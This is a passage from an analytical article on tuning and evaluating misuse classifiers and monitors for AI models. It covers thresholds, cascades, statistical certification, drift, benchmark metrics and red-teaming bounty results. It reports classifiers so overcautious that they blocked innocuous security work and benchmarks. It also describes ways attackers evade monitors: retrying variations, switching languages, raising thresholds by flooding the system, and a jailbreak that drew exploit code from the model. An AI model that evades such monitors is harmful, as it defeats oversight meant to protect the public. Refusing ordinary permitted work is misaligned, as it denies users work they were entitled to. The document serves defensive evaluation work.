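| Ordinary benign prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Long benign prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |

With the heavier miss weight, false alarms more than tripled, and the probe missed about half as many short attacks. The threshold may not explain all of this, because the weights also determine which of the 100 random seeds is selected. For the attention probe, misses on known jailbreaks rose from 1.65% to 2.40%. Lowering the threshold can't cause additional misses, so a different seed must have been selected.

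They also tried hard limits on the FPR, which would have been closer to Anthropic's rule, but found the resulting jumps confusing. With a hard limit, a probe barely over the limit fails outright, while a nearly identical one under it passes.

The early AlphaEvolve search instead scored each probe by its largest weighted error, with a weight of 200 for ordinary false alarms and 4 for misses. If those two weighted errors are the largest, the best threshold is roughly where they are equal, so the false positive rate is about a fiftieth of the miss rate.

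#### What a miss costs in false alarms

Because the weights apply to rates, the price of a missed attack depends on the base rate. With weights $w_{FN}$ and $w_{FP}$ and a base rate of $\pi$, one missed attack costs as much as

$$\frac{w_{FN}}{w_{FP}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

false alarms. The table gives this price for both sets of weights.

| Harmful share of traffic | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
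|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. The change of weights would cause about 4,900 more false alarms and, if the harmful exchanges resemble the short attacks, catch about 8 more of them. That is roughly 600 false alarms for each additional attack caught, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 600 times as bad as a false alarm.

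The table also shows a weakness of fixed weights. They penalize each miss a hundred times more heavily when misuse becomes a hundred times rarer, even though a cyberattack does the same damage however common such requests are. A developer who has decided how heavily to penalize each missed attack should therefore adjust the weights when the base rate of misuse changes. That rate is hard to estimate because the developer sees only the misuse that the classifier or a reviewer catches.

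### Cascades need more than one threshold

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe's threshold determines which traffic (about 5.5%) goes to the second stage, and the threshold on the combined score determines which 0.05% is refused. The cascade can't catch an attack that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 88%. In an earlier cascade built from two guard models, Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, and set the second by the usual WildChat rule.

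The first threshold also determines the cost. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

In the earlier cascade, the first model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average compute was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times that of the second model. A probe uses almost no compute, so the average falls to about 0.055, from the 5.5% of traffic it passes on. This is about an eightfold saving, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

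#### Deciding which cases are uncertain

Kramár and colleagues' cascade can also flag a prompt on the probe's score alone. Its simplest version sends a prompt to a language model if the score is within a set distance of the probe's threshold. They got better results by choosing the lower and upper limits of that range separately, because the two kinds of error are not equally serious.

An invented example shows how lopsided the band can be. Suppose a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, and the probe's scores are true probabilities. Without a second model, the best threshold is about 0.1%. Now add a language model that misses 10% of attacks, wrongly flags 0.1% of benign prompts and costs a fiftieth of a false alarm to run. Passing a prompt with a probability of harm of $\eta$ costs $1000\eta$ on average, flagging it costs $1-\eta$, and asking the language model costs

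$$0.02 + 100\,\eta + 0.001\,(1-\eta).$$

Asking is cheapest between about 0.0023% and 0.97%. Above that, the language model's own misses cost more than a false alarm, so the system should flag the prompt at once, even though it is 99% likely to be innocent. (This assumes that the language model's errors don't depend on the probe's score. In reality, the two will often struggle with the same prompts.)

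In the best of these cascades, Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error than either the probe or Flash did alone. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually raised the error again, presumably because the probe was already right about the easy prompts. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so 8% is only a rough guide.

A developer can reach intermediate trade-offs by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues advise against this for misuse, because attackers can try again. If a borderline request passes half the time, an attacker who tries ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting through at least once.

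As Cunningham and colleagues point out, Anthropic's probe screens for attempts to get harmful help, whereas the first stage of OpenAI's biology safeguards only detects the topic, and a slower reasoning model then assesses the flagged content. The topic is probably easier to recognise than the intent, so OpenAI's first stage can have high recall. But the reasoning model's workload grows with the amount of biology in the traffic, so a product that becomes popular with biologists costs more to monitor even if none of them misuse it.

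### Thresholds for several kinds of harm

Most products screen for more than one harm. The classifiers that Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. If each of three classifiers flags 0.1% of benign traffic, the system flags between 0.1% and 0.3% of it, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Developers therefore have to keep the combined rate of false alarms, across all categories, within what users will tolerate.

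In general, the developer should divide that limit so that one more false alarm would prevent the same expected harm in every category, which rarely means an equal split. Suppose an extra 0.1% of false alarms would raise recall from 80% to 90% for cyberattacks but only from 97% to 98% for biological weapons. If both kinds of request are equally common, the developer should allow the extra false alarms for cyberattacks, unless a missed biology request is more than ten times as harmful as a missed cyberattack request.

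Separate thresholds can also miss exchanges that are slightly suspicious in several ways. With $h_k$ for the harm from category $k$, $\eta_k$ for its probability and $r$ for the cost of stepping in, the cheapest rule is to step in when

$$\sum_k h_k\,\eta_k > r,$$

provided that the harms add up and stepping in prevents them. Suppose stepping in costs 1, a cyberattack costs 1,000 and a biological attack costs 10,000. The separate thresholds are then 0.1% and 0.01%. A question about the security of laboratory equipment might have probabilities of 0.06% and 0.006%. It stays below both thresholds, but the expected harm is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$, so the system should step in.

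This rule needs probabilities that are comparable across categories, which few misuse classifiers provide. Setting a separate threshold for each category is cruder, but a developer can measure and adjust each one independently. Separate thresholds also allow a different response to each harm, such as switching to a weaker model for biology and blocking distillation outright.

### How many examples does a threshold need?

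Suppose a developer runs a classifier on 10,000 benign exchanges and it flags ten of them. The measured false positive rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. On a million benign exchanges a day, that range corresponds to about 500 to 1,800 false alarms.

To certify that the true rate is below 0.1%, the developer has to observe a lower rate in the sample. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, a sample of $n$ exchanges would contain no flags with probability $0.999^n$, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 exchanges. So 3,000 benign exchanges without a single flag are enough for 95% confidence. Each flag raises the number required:

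| Flags in the sample | Benign exchanges needed | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 0.06% |
| 100 | 118,000 | 0.08% |

Benign conversations are plentiful, so a large developer can reach these numbers. Recall is harder to establish because real attacks are scarce. Catching 29 out of 29 attacks shows with 95% confidence that recall is above 90%, but only for attacks like those 29. Attacks written by the same few red-teamers also resemble one another, so 29 of them may provide much less evidence than 29 independent ones.

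#### Building the guarantee into the threshold

Usually the developer chooses the threshold on the same sample that measures it. Neyman-Pearson classification, a branch of statistics that limits one type of error and minimises the other, has a simple way of doing this safely. The developer sorts the scores of $n$ benign exchanges and uses the $k$-th highest as the threshold, so that the classifier flags $k-1$ of them. If there are no ties, the true FPR exceeds a limit $\alpha$ with probability

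$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le k-1\big).$$

This holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, because the true FPR can exceed $\alpha$ only if fewer than $k$ sampled exchanges come from the highest-scoring share $\alpha$ of benign traffic. How many do depends only on chance. For a limit of 0.1% and a sample of 10,000 exchanges, a developer can set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which flags four exchanges in the sample and leaves a 3% risk of exceeding the limit.

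Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise. It keeps the FPR below the limit on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, but not in 95% of them. It acts as if the sample contained one more exchange that the classifier wrongly flags, and lowers the threshold as far as

$$\frac{\text{flags in the sample} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

allows. The method also works for other losses between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the threshold rises, or, for misses, as it falls.

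For 10,000 benign exchanges and a limit of 0.1%, the approaches compare like this:

| Rule | Flags in the sample | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR is above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the limit in the sample | 10 | 0.11% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 0.10% | 46% |
| Neyman-Pearson, 95% confidence | 4 | 0.05% | 3% |

A threshold that exactly matches the false-alarm limit in the sample will exceed that limit in use more often than not. Guaranteeing the limit with 95% confidence lowers recall, because the developer gives up, on average, half of the false alarms the limit allows. With a sample of 100,000 exchanges, the safe threshold allows more than 80 of a possible 100 flags, so collecting more data is an easy way to recover that recall.

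### Certifying a prompt when there is no score

Setting a threshold requires a score, but many prompted guard models return only a verdict. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) note that neither the Claude API nor OpenAI's reasoning models return token probabilities. The developer can still change the guard's instructions, so Jawad and colleagues search for a prompt with a certified miss rate.

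Their simpler method writes 20 candidate prompts using training data and tests each one on separate attacks. For a prompt that misses $k$ of $m$ attacks, it computes the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is the miss rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only $\beta$:

$$\text{Beta}^{-1}(1-\beta;\; k+1,\; m-k).$$

The method discards every prompt whose bound is above the target, then keeps the remaining prompt that lets the most benign inputs pass.

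Each of the 20 prompts tested could pass by luck, so the method divides the permitted 10% risk of a wrong certificate by 20 and uses $\beta = 0.005$ for each prompt. A prompt that misses 3 of 100 attacks then has an upper bound of about 10.5%, which narrowly fails a 10% target. If it had been the only candidate, the bound would have been about 6.6%. The same correction applies when a developer tests 20 classifiers, each with a threshold fixed in advance, and deploys the one that looks best.

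The simpler method found no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12 tests on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model processes. The other method rewrites prompts in response to earlier results and found a certifiable prompt in all 12 tests. This repeated rewriting could overfit prompts to the attacks used for certification, so the method gets limited information about those attacks. It first predicts a prompt's risk from the training data, and often the only feedback it gets from the certification data is that they confirm the prediction.

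Whenever either method certified a prompt, the miss rate on new test data stayed below the target. But the targets were 10%, 20% and 30%, and meeting the strictest one caused many false alarms. With gpt-5.4-mini as the guard, the certified prompt missed 1% of attacks in one dataset and blocked 22% of harmless inputs. That false alarm rate would be too high for refusing users, though the prompt might work as the first stage of a cascade. Jawad and colleagues leave policies with several categories of harm to future work.

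### Why a threshold stops working

All these guarantees assume that the sampled exchanges and future ones are independent draws from the same traffic, or at least that their order doesn't matter. More data reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for changes in the traffic.

New users and new topics change the mix of benign exchanges, which can change the FPR. The rolling-means probe wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.71% of short hard negatives. If hard negatives make up 1% of benign traffic, the overall FPR is 0.76%. If security engineers discover the product and that share rises to 5%, the FPR rises to 1.0%, even though the probe and its error rate on each kind of prompt are unchanged. Longer conversations can also raise the FPR, as happened with the maximum-based probes.

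Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds using benign prompts unrelated to coding, then measured a false alarm rate of 0.7% on coding prompts. This estimate is therefore more realistic than one from another sample of the kind of prompts used to set the thresholds.

Upgrading the assistant can also invalidate a threshold. A probe reads a specific model's activations, so a new model needs a newly trained probe, and the old threshold doesn't apply to the new probe's scores. A separate guard model can stay the same, but the answers it screens will change.

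Attackers are a harder problem because they look for exchanges that the sample didn't contain. Even if their tactics don't change, a certified miss rate is the chance that one random attack gets through, and someone who keeps trying can have a higher chance of success. If each variation of a request independently has a 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 variations has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

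#### What a developer can see

A rise in false alarms is easy to detect. A system that flags 0.05% of a million daily exchanges produces about 500 flags a day, and chance alone would rarely change that by more than 50. If the rate rises to 0.06%, the extra 100 flags stand out on the first day.

A fall in recall can go almost unnoticed. Suppose ten exchanges in a million are harmful, and a new jailbreak reduces the classifier's recall from 90% to 10%. The classifier then produces eight fewer flags per million exchanges, which is far less than the normal daily variation. The developer needs other ways to detect the fall, such as red-teaming, bug bounties and reviews of random unflagged conversations.

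A developer who detects a change can move the threshold, retrain the classifier or change the definition of harm. Moving the threshold is quickest, and a new sample of recent traffic is enough to restore the old flag rate. Automating this on live traffic would be risky, however. If the system always flags the top 0.1% of exchanges, and an organised campaign makes up 0.2% of traffic, at least half of the campaign gets through. Worse, attackers could send many obviously harmful requests to raise the threshold for everything else.

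Retraining the classifier takes longer than changing the threshold and requires examples of the new traffic, but it can improve how the classifier ranks outputs, which a new threshold can't do. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and identify false positives.

### The thresholds of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards it had deliberately made too strict. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

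That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of requests that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their system, because a session can contain many requests. If a session has 20 requests and flags occur independently, flagging 5% of sessions corresponds to flagging about 0.26% of requests, while a rate of 0.05% per request would affect about 1% of sessions. Flags probably cluster in the sessions of biologists and security engineers, so the real rate per request may well have been higher than 0.26%.

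Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's approach as a "safety margin". The classifiers block even requests that are probably benign and let through only those that look clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and acknowledged that the classifiers would block a large share of low-risk security work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find.

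The fallback to a weaker model helps to justify a wide margin. If an answer from Opus 4.8 is only a tenth as bad for an innocent user as a refusal, and would give an attacker little help, the best threshold on the probability of harm is about ten times lower than it would be with refusals. Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the company blocked almost all biology at first.

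#### Complaints

Anthropic's Dianne Penn had warned that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Many users still found the classifiers too strict. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, said the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media.

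The fallbacks also interfered with independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Fallbacks can therefore average under 5% of sessions and still make the model nearly unusable for some groups of users.

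#### Three changes in three months

The first major change made the classifiers stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic argued that the technique only got the model to do routine defensive work that many weaker models could also do, but it trained a new cyber classifier.

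The new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts this figure is based on. Establishing a rate above 99% with 95% confidence would require about 300 attempts, all blocked. Anthropic says the new classifier also flags benign coding and debugging requests more often than before. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so the original cyber classifier lasted about three weeks.

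On 7 August, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

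By 1 September, some users could also expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The article also gives a figure of 85% for biology, which is probably the August reduction, not a further one. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

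The August reduction in fallbacks doesn't show how much the classifier improved. The new constitution changed which requests count as harmful, so many fallbacks disappeared because Anthropic no longer wanted to block those topics. A higher threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but the classifier would have missed more misuse. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rates. Running the old and new classifiers on the same set of dangerous requests would show whether the new one misses more of them.

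## How is a monitor's performance judged?

A developer deciding whether to deploy a monitor needs to know how much misuse it catches at a false positive rate that users will tolerate. Many published evaluations instead report metrics such as performance averaged over all thresholds, or F1 on a test set where half the examples are harmful. Those metrics are easier to produce, but a monitor can score well on them and still be useless in production.

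### What the summary numbers average over

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) averages recall equally over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. Only a thousandth of that range lies below 0.1%, which is roughly where Anthropic sets its thresholds. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 could therefore catch 99% of harmful exchanges at a false positive rate of 0.1%, or none of them if 1% of benign exchanges score higher than every harmful one. This is how model A in the earlier two-model example could have the higher AUROC and still catch nothing when the false positive rate was capped at 1%.

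Partial AUC averages recall over false positive rates up to a chosen limit, so what it measures depends on that limit. Thorat and Caines used a limit of 30%, which gives little information about performance at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Average precision goes through the thresholds from strictest to loosest and averages precision, weighting each threshold by the recall it adds:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k,$$

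where $R_k$ and $P_k$ are recall and precision at threshold $k$. It reacts more strongly than AUROC to a few benign exchanges with very high scores. But precision depends on the base rate, so average precision does too, and it counts thresholds with a recall of 5% that no developer would choose.

F1 measures performance at a single threshold, and researchers often report it at whichever threshold scores best on each test set. Recall at a fixed low false positive rate also measures performance at a single threshold, but one a developer might use in practice.

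Suppose a monitor scores each exchange as high, medium or low. It gives a high score to half of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of benign ones, a medium score to the other half of harmful exchanges and 0.9% of benign ones, and a low score to the remaining 99% of benign ones. The table shows how it performs on a balanced test set and on traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful.

| Measure | Half harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
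|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Average precision | 0.994 | 0.029 |
| Best F1 | 0.995 | 0.087 |
| Average recall up to an FPR of 0.1% | 25% | 25% |
| Recall at an FPR of 0.1% | 50% | 50% |

On the balanced test, the first three measures look almost perfect. In real traffic, flagging only the high scores produces 20 false alarms for every correct flag, and flagging the medium scores as well raises that to 100. The developer could have foreseen this problem before launch only from the two measures restricted to low false positive rates.

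*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* avoids F1 for this reason and reports recall at an FPR of at most 10%. The measure is sound, but the limit is generous. The monitor in the table has a recall of 100% at an FPR of 10%, but 50% at an FPR of 0.1%.

### Flags that come at the wrong time

None of these measures depends on when a monitor raises its flag. A flag counts as a success even if an AI agent has already sent stolen data to an attacker and nobody can get it back. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore marks a window in each harmful run, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carries out the overall goal, and gives credit only if the first flag falls inside that window.

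In runs where a user pursued a harmful goal over several steps, a monitor that judged the whole conversation had an AUROC of 0.96 and a recall of 96%, but only 17% of its first flags came inside the window. When the same model rated only the agent's current action, AUROC barely changed and the share of first flags inside the window rose to 43%.

Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. The strict score probably exaggerates this problem, because an early flag on a real attacker is much better than a late one, and many of the early flags came just one message before the window opened. But early flags were often for preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves, and a monitor that flags such steps will also interrupt people with no harmful intent.

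### What guard-model benchmarks show

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They ran jailbreaks through several filters, which checked the prompt and, in most cases, the answer. At least one filter could detect nearly every type of attack, so they suggest that earlier work overestimated how often jailbreaks succeed in practice.

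Being caught by "at least one filter" is a weak standard, however, because the filters' results varied widely. With one attack on Llama 2, 57% of harmful prompts got past OpenAI's moderation filter, 35% got past Llama Guard and 2% got past PromptGuard. A developer could run every filter and block whatever any of them flags, but would then get every filter's false alarms as well.

The pass rates also include attacks that would have failed anyway. The same attack got harmful answers from an unfiltered Llama 2 only 17% of the time, so most of the prompts that passed OpenAI's filter were probably harmless in effect. The important measure is how often a prompt passes the filters and also gets a harmful answer. Xin and colleagues define success this way, but detection rates alone don't measure it.

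A monitor's block rate on harmful prompts means little without its block rate on benign prompts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) subtracts the benign rate from the harmful rate. In one test outside the ordinary text channel, two text-only guards blocked none of 100 harmful inputs and none of 200 benign inputs, so they weren't distinguishing between inputs at all. With only the harmful block rate, the inputs might have seemed hard to judge.

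On ordinary text, which of the two guards looked better depended on the benign prompts used. With everyday benign prompts, the gap between harmful and benign block rates was 87 points for the first guard and 80 for the second. With deliberately difficult benign prompts, the gap was 22 points for the first guard and 71 for the second.

A guard model can have good F1 scores and still have the same weakness. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, reports a test of its developers' own guard models. One of them came within a point of Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version on all four average F1 scores. Of a thousand harmless OR-Bench prompts that look toxic, the new guards flagged 7.2% and 14.9%, while Qwen3Guard models flagged 72.7% to 82.2%. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and people may disagree about whether some of the prompts are harmless. Even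 so, users would easily notice a difference this large, which the F1 scores barely reflect.

### Why an average needs breaking down

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes a small classifier that tracks how a model's activations change from layer to layer. Its average false positive rate on seven benign tasks was between 1.1% and 1.4%, depending on the model. It flagged nothing in the code and maths tasks, but flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of the general instructions in Alpaca. The same classifier would therefore produce far fewer false positives on a coding assistant than on a general chatbot, and neither rate would match the average.

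F1 varies even more between test sets. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested an existing guard model that had an F1 of 52.9% on ToxicChat and 98.3% on SimpleSafetyTests. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 there. Averaging the two scores therefore combines a measure of how well the guard tells harmful prompts from harmless ones with a measure of how often it flags harmful prompts, which has no penalty for false alarms.

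#### Topic and wording

Lek and colleagues counted false alarms on NotInject, a set of benign prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. One guard, Granite, flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word (1.77%) and 12 of 113 with three (10.62%). The counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the guard seems more likely to flag benign prompts that contain more of these words.

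ShieldGemma flagged none of these prompts, possibly because it wasn't built to detect injections and so ignores injection vocabulary. But in the safety benchmark *TRACE*, ShieldGemma guards had much higher false positive rates than false negative rates in every setting. A perfect result on one set of hard negatives therefore doesn't carry over to other topics.

A monitor's performance also depends on the type of attack. YuFeng-XGuard-8B is one of the strongest guards compared in *TRACE*, but its F1 on final answers fell to 35% under the most damaging attack strategy.

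#### Language

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of Llama Guard on requests for misinformation in eight languages. Each language had over 83,000 requests, built from the same 440 templates. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the requests in English and 9.1% of those in Igbo, a language of Nigeria.

Many of the requests don't fit any of Llama Guard's harm categories, which helps to explain the low rate in English. This doesn't explain the gap between languages, because the requests were the same in each one. The gap also doesn't simply follow the amount of available training text, since Llama Guard flagged 50.3% of the requests in Urdu, more than in English. The test contained no benign requests, so the higher rate could mean that Llama Guard recognizes harmful requests better in Urdu or just that it flags more Urdu text, harmful or not.

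A developer could use benign prompts in each language to tell whether the scores had only shifted or the ranking had become worse. A separate threshold for each language would fix a shift, but poor ranking requires better training data or a translation step before the classifier.

Attackers can choose the language, so a monitor's worst result in any language matters more than its average. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of attacks in English and 20% in other languages. If 95% of attacks are in English, its overall recall is 86.5%, but this falls to 20% once attackers learn about the gap and switch languages.

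#### Length

Results should also be broken down by conversation length, for the same reason. The attention-weighted probe that Google DeepMind trained on short text caught most short attacks but few very long ones, so testing it only on short prompts would have made it look safe.

Dividing a test set too finely leaves too few examples in each group. Ten languages, ten topics and three length ranges make 300 combinations, so 417 harmful prompts would average fewer than two per combination. Researchers should choose the most important divisions before they see the results, because with 300 small groups, the monitor's performance on some will look terrible by chance.

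### Who decides what counts as a miss?

Every measure described so far assumes correct labels. Nobody can read millions of exchanges, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges to label them, and these judges are more reliable for some labels than others.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two judge models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, to assess more than seven million responses from 21 language models. The judges gave similar estimates of how often those models refused harmless prompts, but differed substantially on how often they gave harmful help.

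A refusal is usually clear from its wording, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires knowledge of the subject and the policy. False alarm rates on prompts known to be benign are therefore easier to trust than recall figures that depend on a judge's reading of an answer. Identifying when harm began is harder still. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, two models marked the message where harm began in each of 40 runs, and they agreed in only 67.5% of them.

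When misuse is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can seriously distort a monitor's measured recall. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The judge that supplies the labels gets all 100 right but also labels 0.5% of the benign exchanges, about 5,000, as harmful. If the monitor's false alarms are independent of the judge's mistakes, it flags about 5 of those 5,000. Its measured recall is then 95 out of 5,100, or 1.9%, although its true recall is 90%. If the monitor and the judge make the same mistakes, measured recall is higher, even though the monitor is no better at catching misuse.

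#### Estimating the misses in real traffic

People who review flagged exchanges can measure precision, but they never see the misses. There are two main ways to estimate recall anyway.

A developer can send known harmful exchanges through the production system and count how many it flags. This tests the whole system, including the software around the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can amount to effective jailbreaks. A test of the classifier alone would miss these bugs. The same exchanges can also show whether human reviewers recognise harm.

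However, the result applies only to attacks like the planted ones. If the developer reuses attacks from the training data, the estimate will be too high. New attacks from people who haven't seen that data are better, but they are still limited to what those people can think of.

Sampling unflagged traffic can find misuse that nobody thought of, but it takes an enormous amount of labelling. If 10 of a million unflagged exchanges are harmful, a reviewer who picks at random has to read about 100,000 to find one. Developers can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and correct for this afterwards. With $N_s$ unflagged exchanges in score range $s$, of which reviewers label $n_s$ and find $h_s$ harmful, the estimated number of misses is

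$$\sum_s N_s\,\frac{h_s}{n_s}.$$

Suppose a monitor has caught 90 attacks, and 5,000 exchanges scored just below its threshold. Reviewers label 1,000 of these and find two attacks, which suggests 10 misses in that range. They also label 1,000 of the 995,000 exchanges that scored lower and find none. The best estimate of recall is 90%. But the attack rate in the larger group could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 more misses and a recall of only 3%. To rule out more than 10 misses in that group, reviewers would have to label about 300,000 exchanges and find no attacks.

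A second, different monitor can help estimate the first monitor's recall, the share of all attacks it catches. If the first monitor catches 90 attacks, the second catches 60, and 54 appear on both lists, then the first caught 90% of the attacks the second found. That suggests about 100 attacks in total, but only if the two monitors' misses are unrelated. The method tends to overestimate recall because attacks that fool both monitors appear on neither list.

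### What red-teaming measures

Red-teamers look for new attacks that test sets don't contain. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, red-teamers received access to a guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried to find one approach that would get detailed answers to all eight, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000.

To grade the answers, language models first wrote a rubric for each question, listing key information based on the answers of a model without safeguards. A language model then counted how many rubric items an attacker's answer contained. The answer succeeded if it contained at least half as many rubric items as the unguarded model's answer.

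An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. This standard is consistent but arbitrary. An attack that gets complete answers to five questions doesn't count, while one that gets half-complete answers to six does, even though the missing half may be what makes an answer usable.

#### Vulnerabilities per query

The main measure divides the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries, because some systems received far more testing than others. The paper gives the rate per thousand queries, but the numbers are easier to compare per million. The 95% interval comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For a count of $k$, the limits $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{high}}$ on the expected count satisfy

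$$P\big(\text{Poisson}(\lambda_{\text{low}}) \ge k\big) = P\big(\text{Poisson}(\lambda_{\text{high}}) \le k\big) = 0.025.$$

Dividing both limits by the number of queries gives the interval for the rate.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
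| Cascade of two guard models | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. Cunningham and colleagues present the last system as the most robust of the four because it has the lowest rate, but one more vulnerability would have raised its rate above those of the two middle systems.

Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is fairer. The oldest and newest systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them. If they were equally vulnerable, the newest would have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and if they were as vulnerable as the oldest, they would do that well by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust than the old one, but there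 is almost no evidence about which of them is best. The researchers would have needed about 2.4 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the old rate.

These calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't. A red-teamer may send thousands of variations of one bad idea, and two reported vulnerabilities may use the same trick. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger.

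The rules for red-teamers also changed. For the last two systems, queries no longer used up their credits, which may have encouraged more low-effort attempts and so lowered the rate. Anthropic also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so red-teamers had less reason to report an attack that answered six of the eight. But they now received sample questions with their rubrics, which should have made them more effective. It is hard to say whether these changes raised or lowered the rate overall.

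#### Time to discovery

Time measures effort more directly than the number of queries does, but red-teamers reported their own hours and found only a few vulnerabilities in each system. The only vulnerability found in the newest system took 30 hours. The fastest discovery in each of the other three systems took less time, but the fastest of 13 discoveries, for example, will usually be faster than a single discovery even if the systems are equally hard to break.

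The total effort is more informative. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one vulnerability. With the same Poisson limits, the average effort per vulnerability could be from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

#### Universal jailbreaks

In 198,000 queries to the newest system, no red-teamer got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Four attacks achieved this against the oldest system in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce no such attack about a third of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak evidence that the newest system is harder to break.

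A bounty measures what its participants could do with the time and tools they had. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Cost, delay and harm to legitimate users

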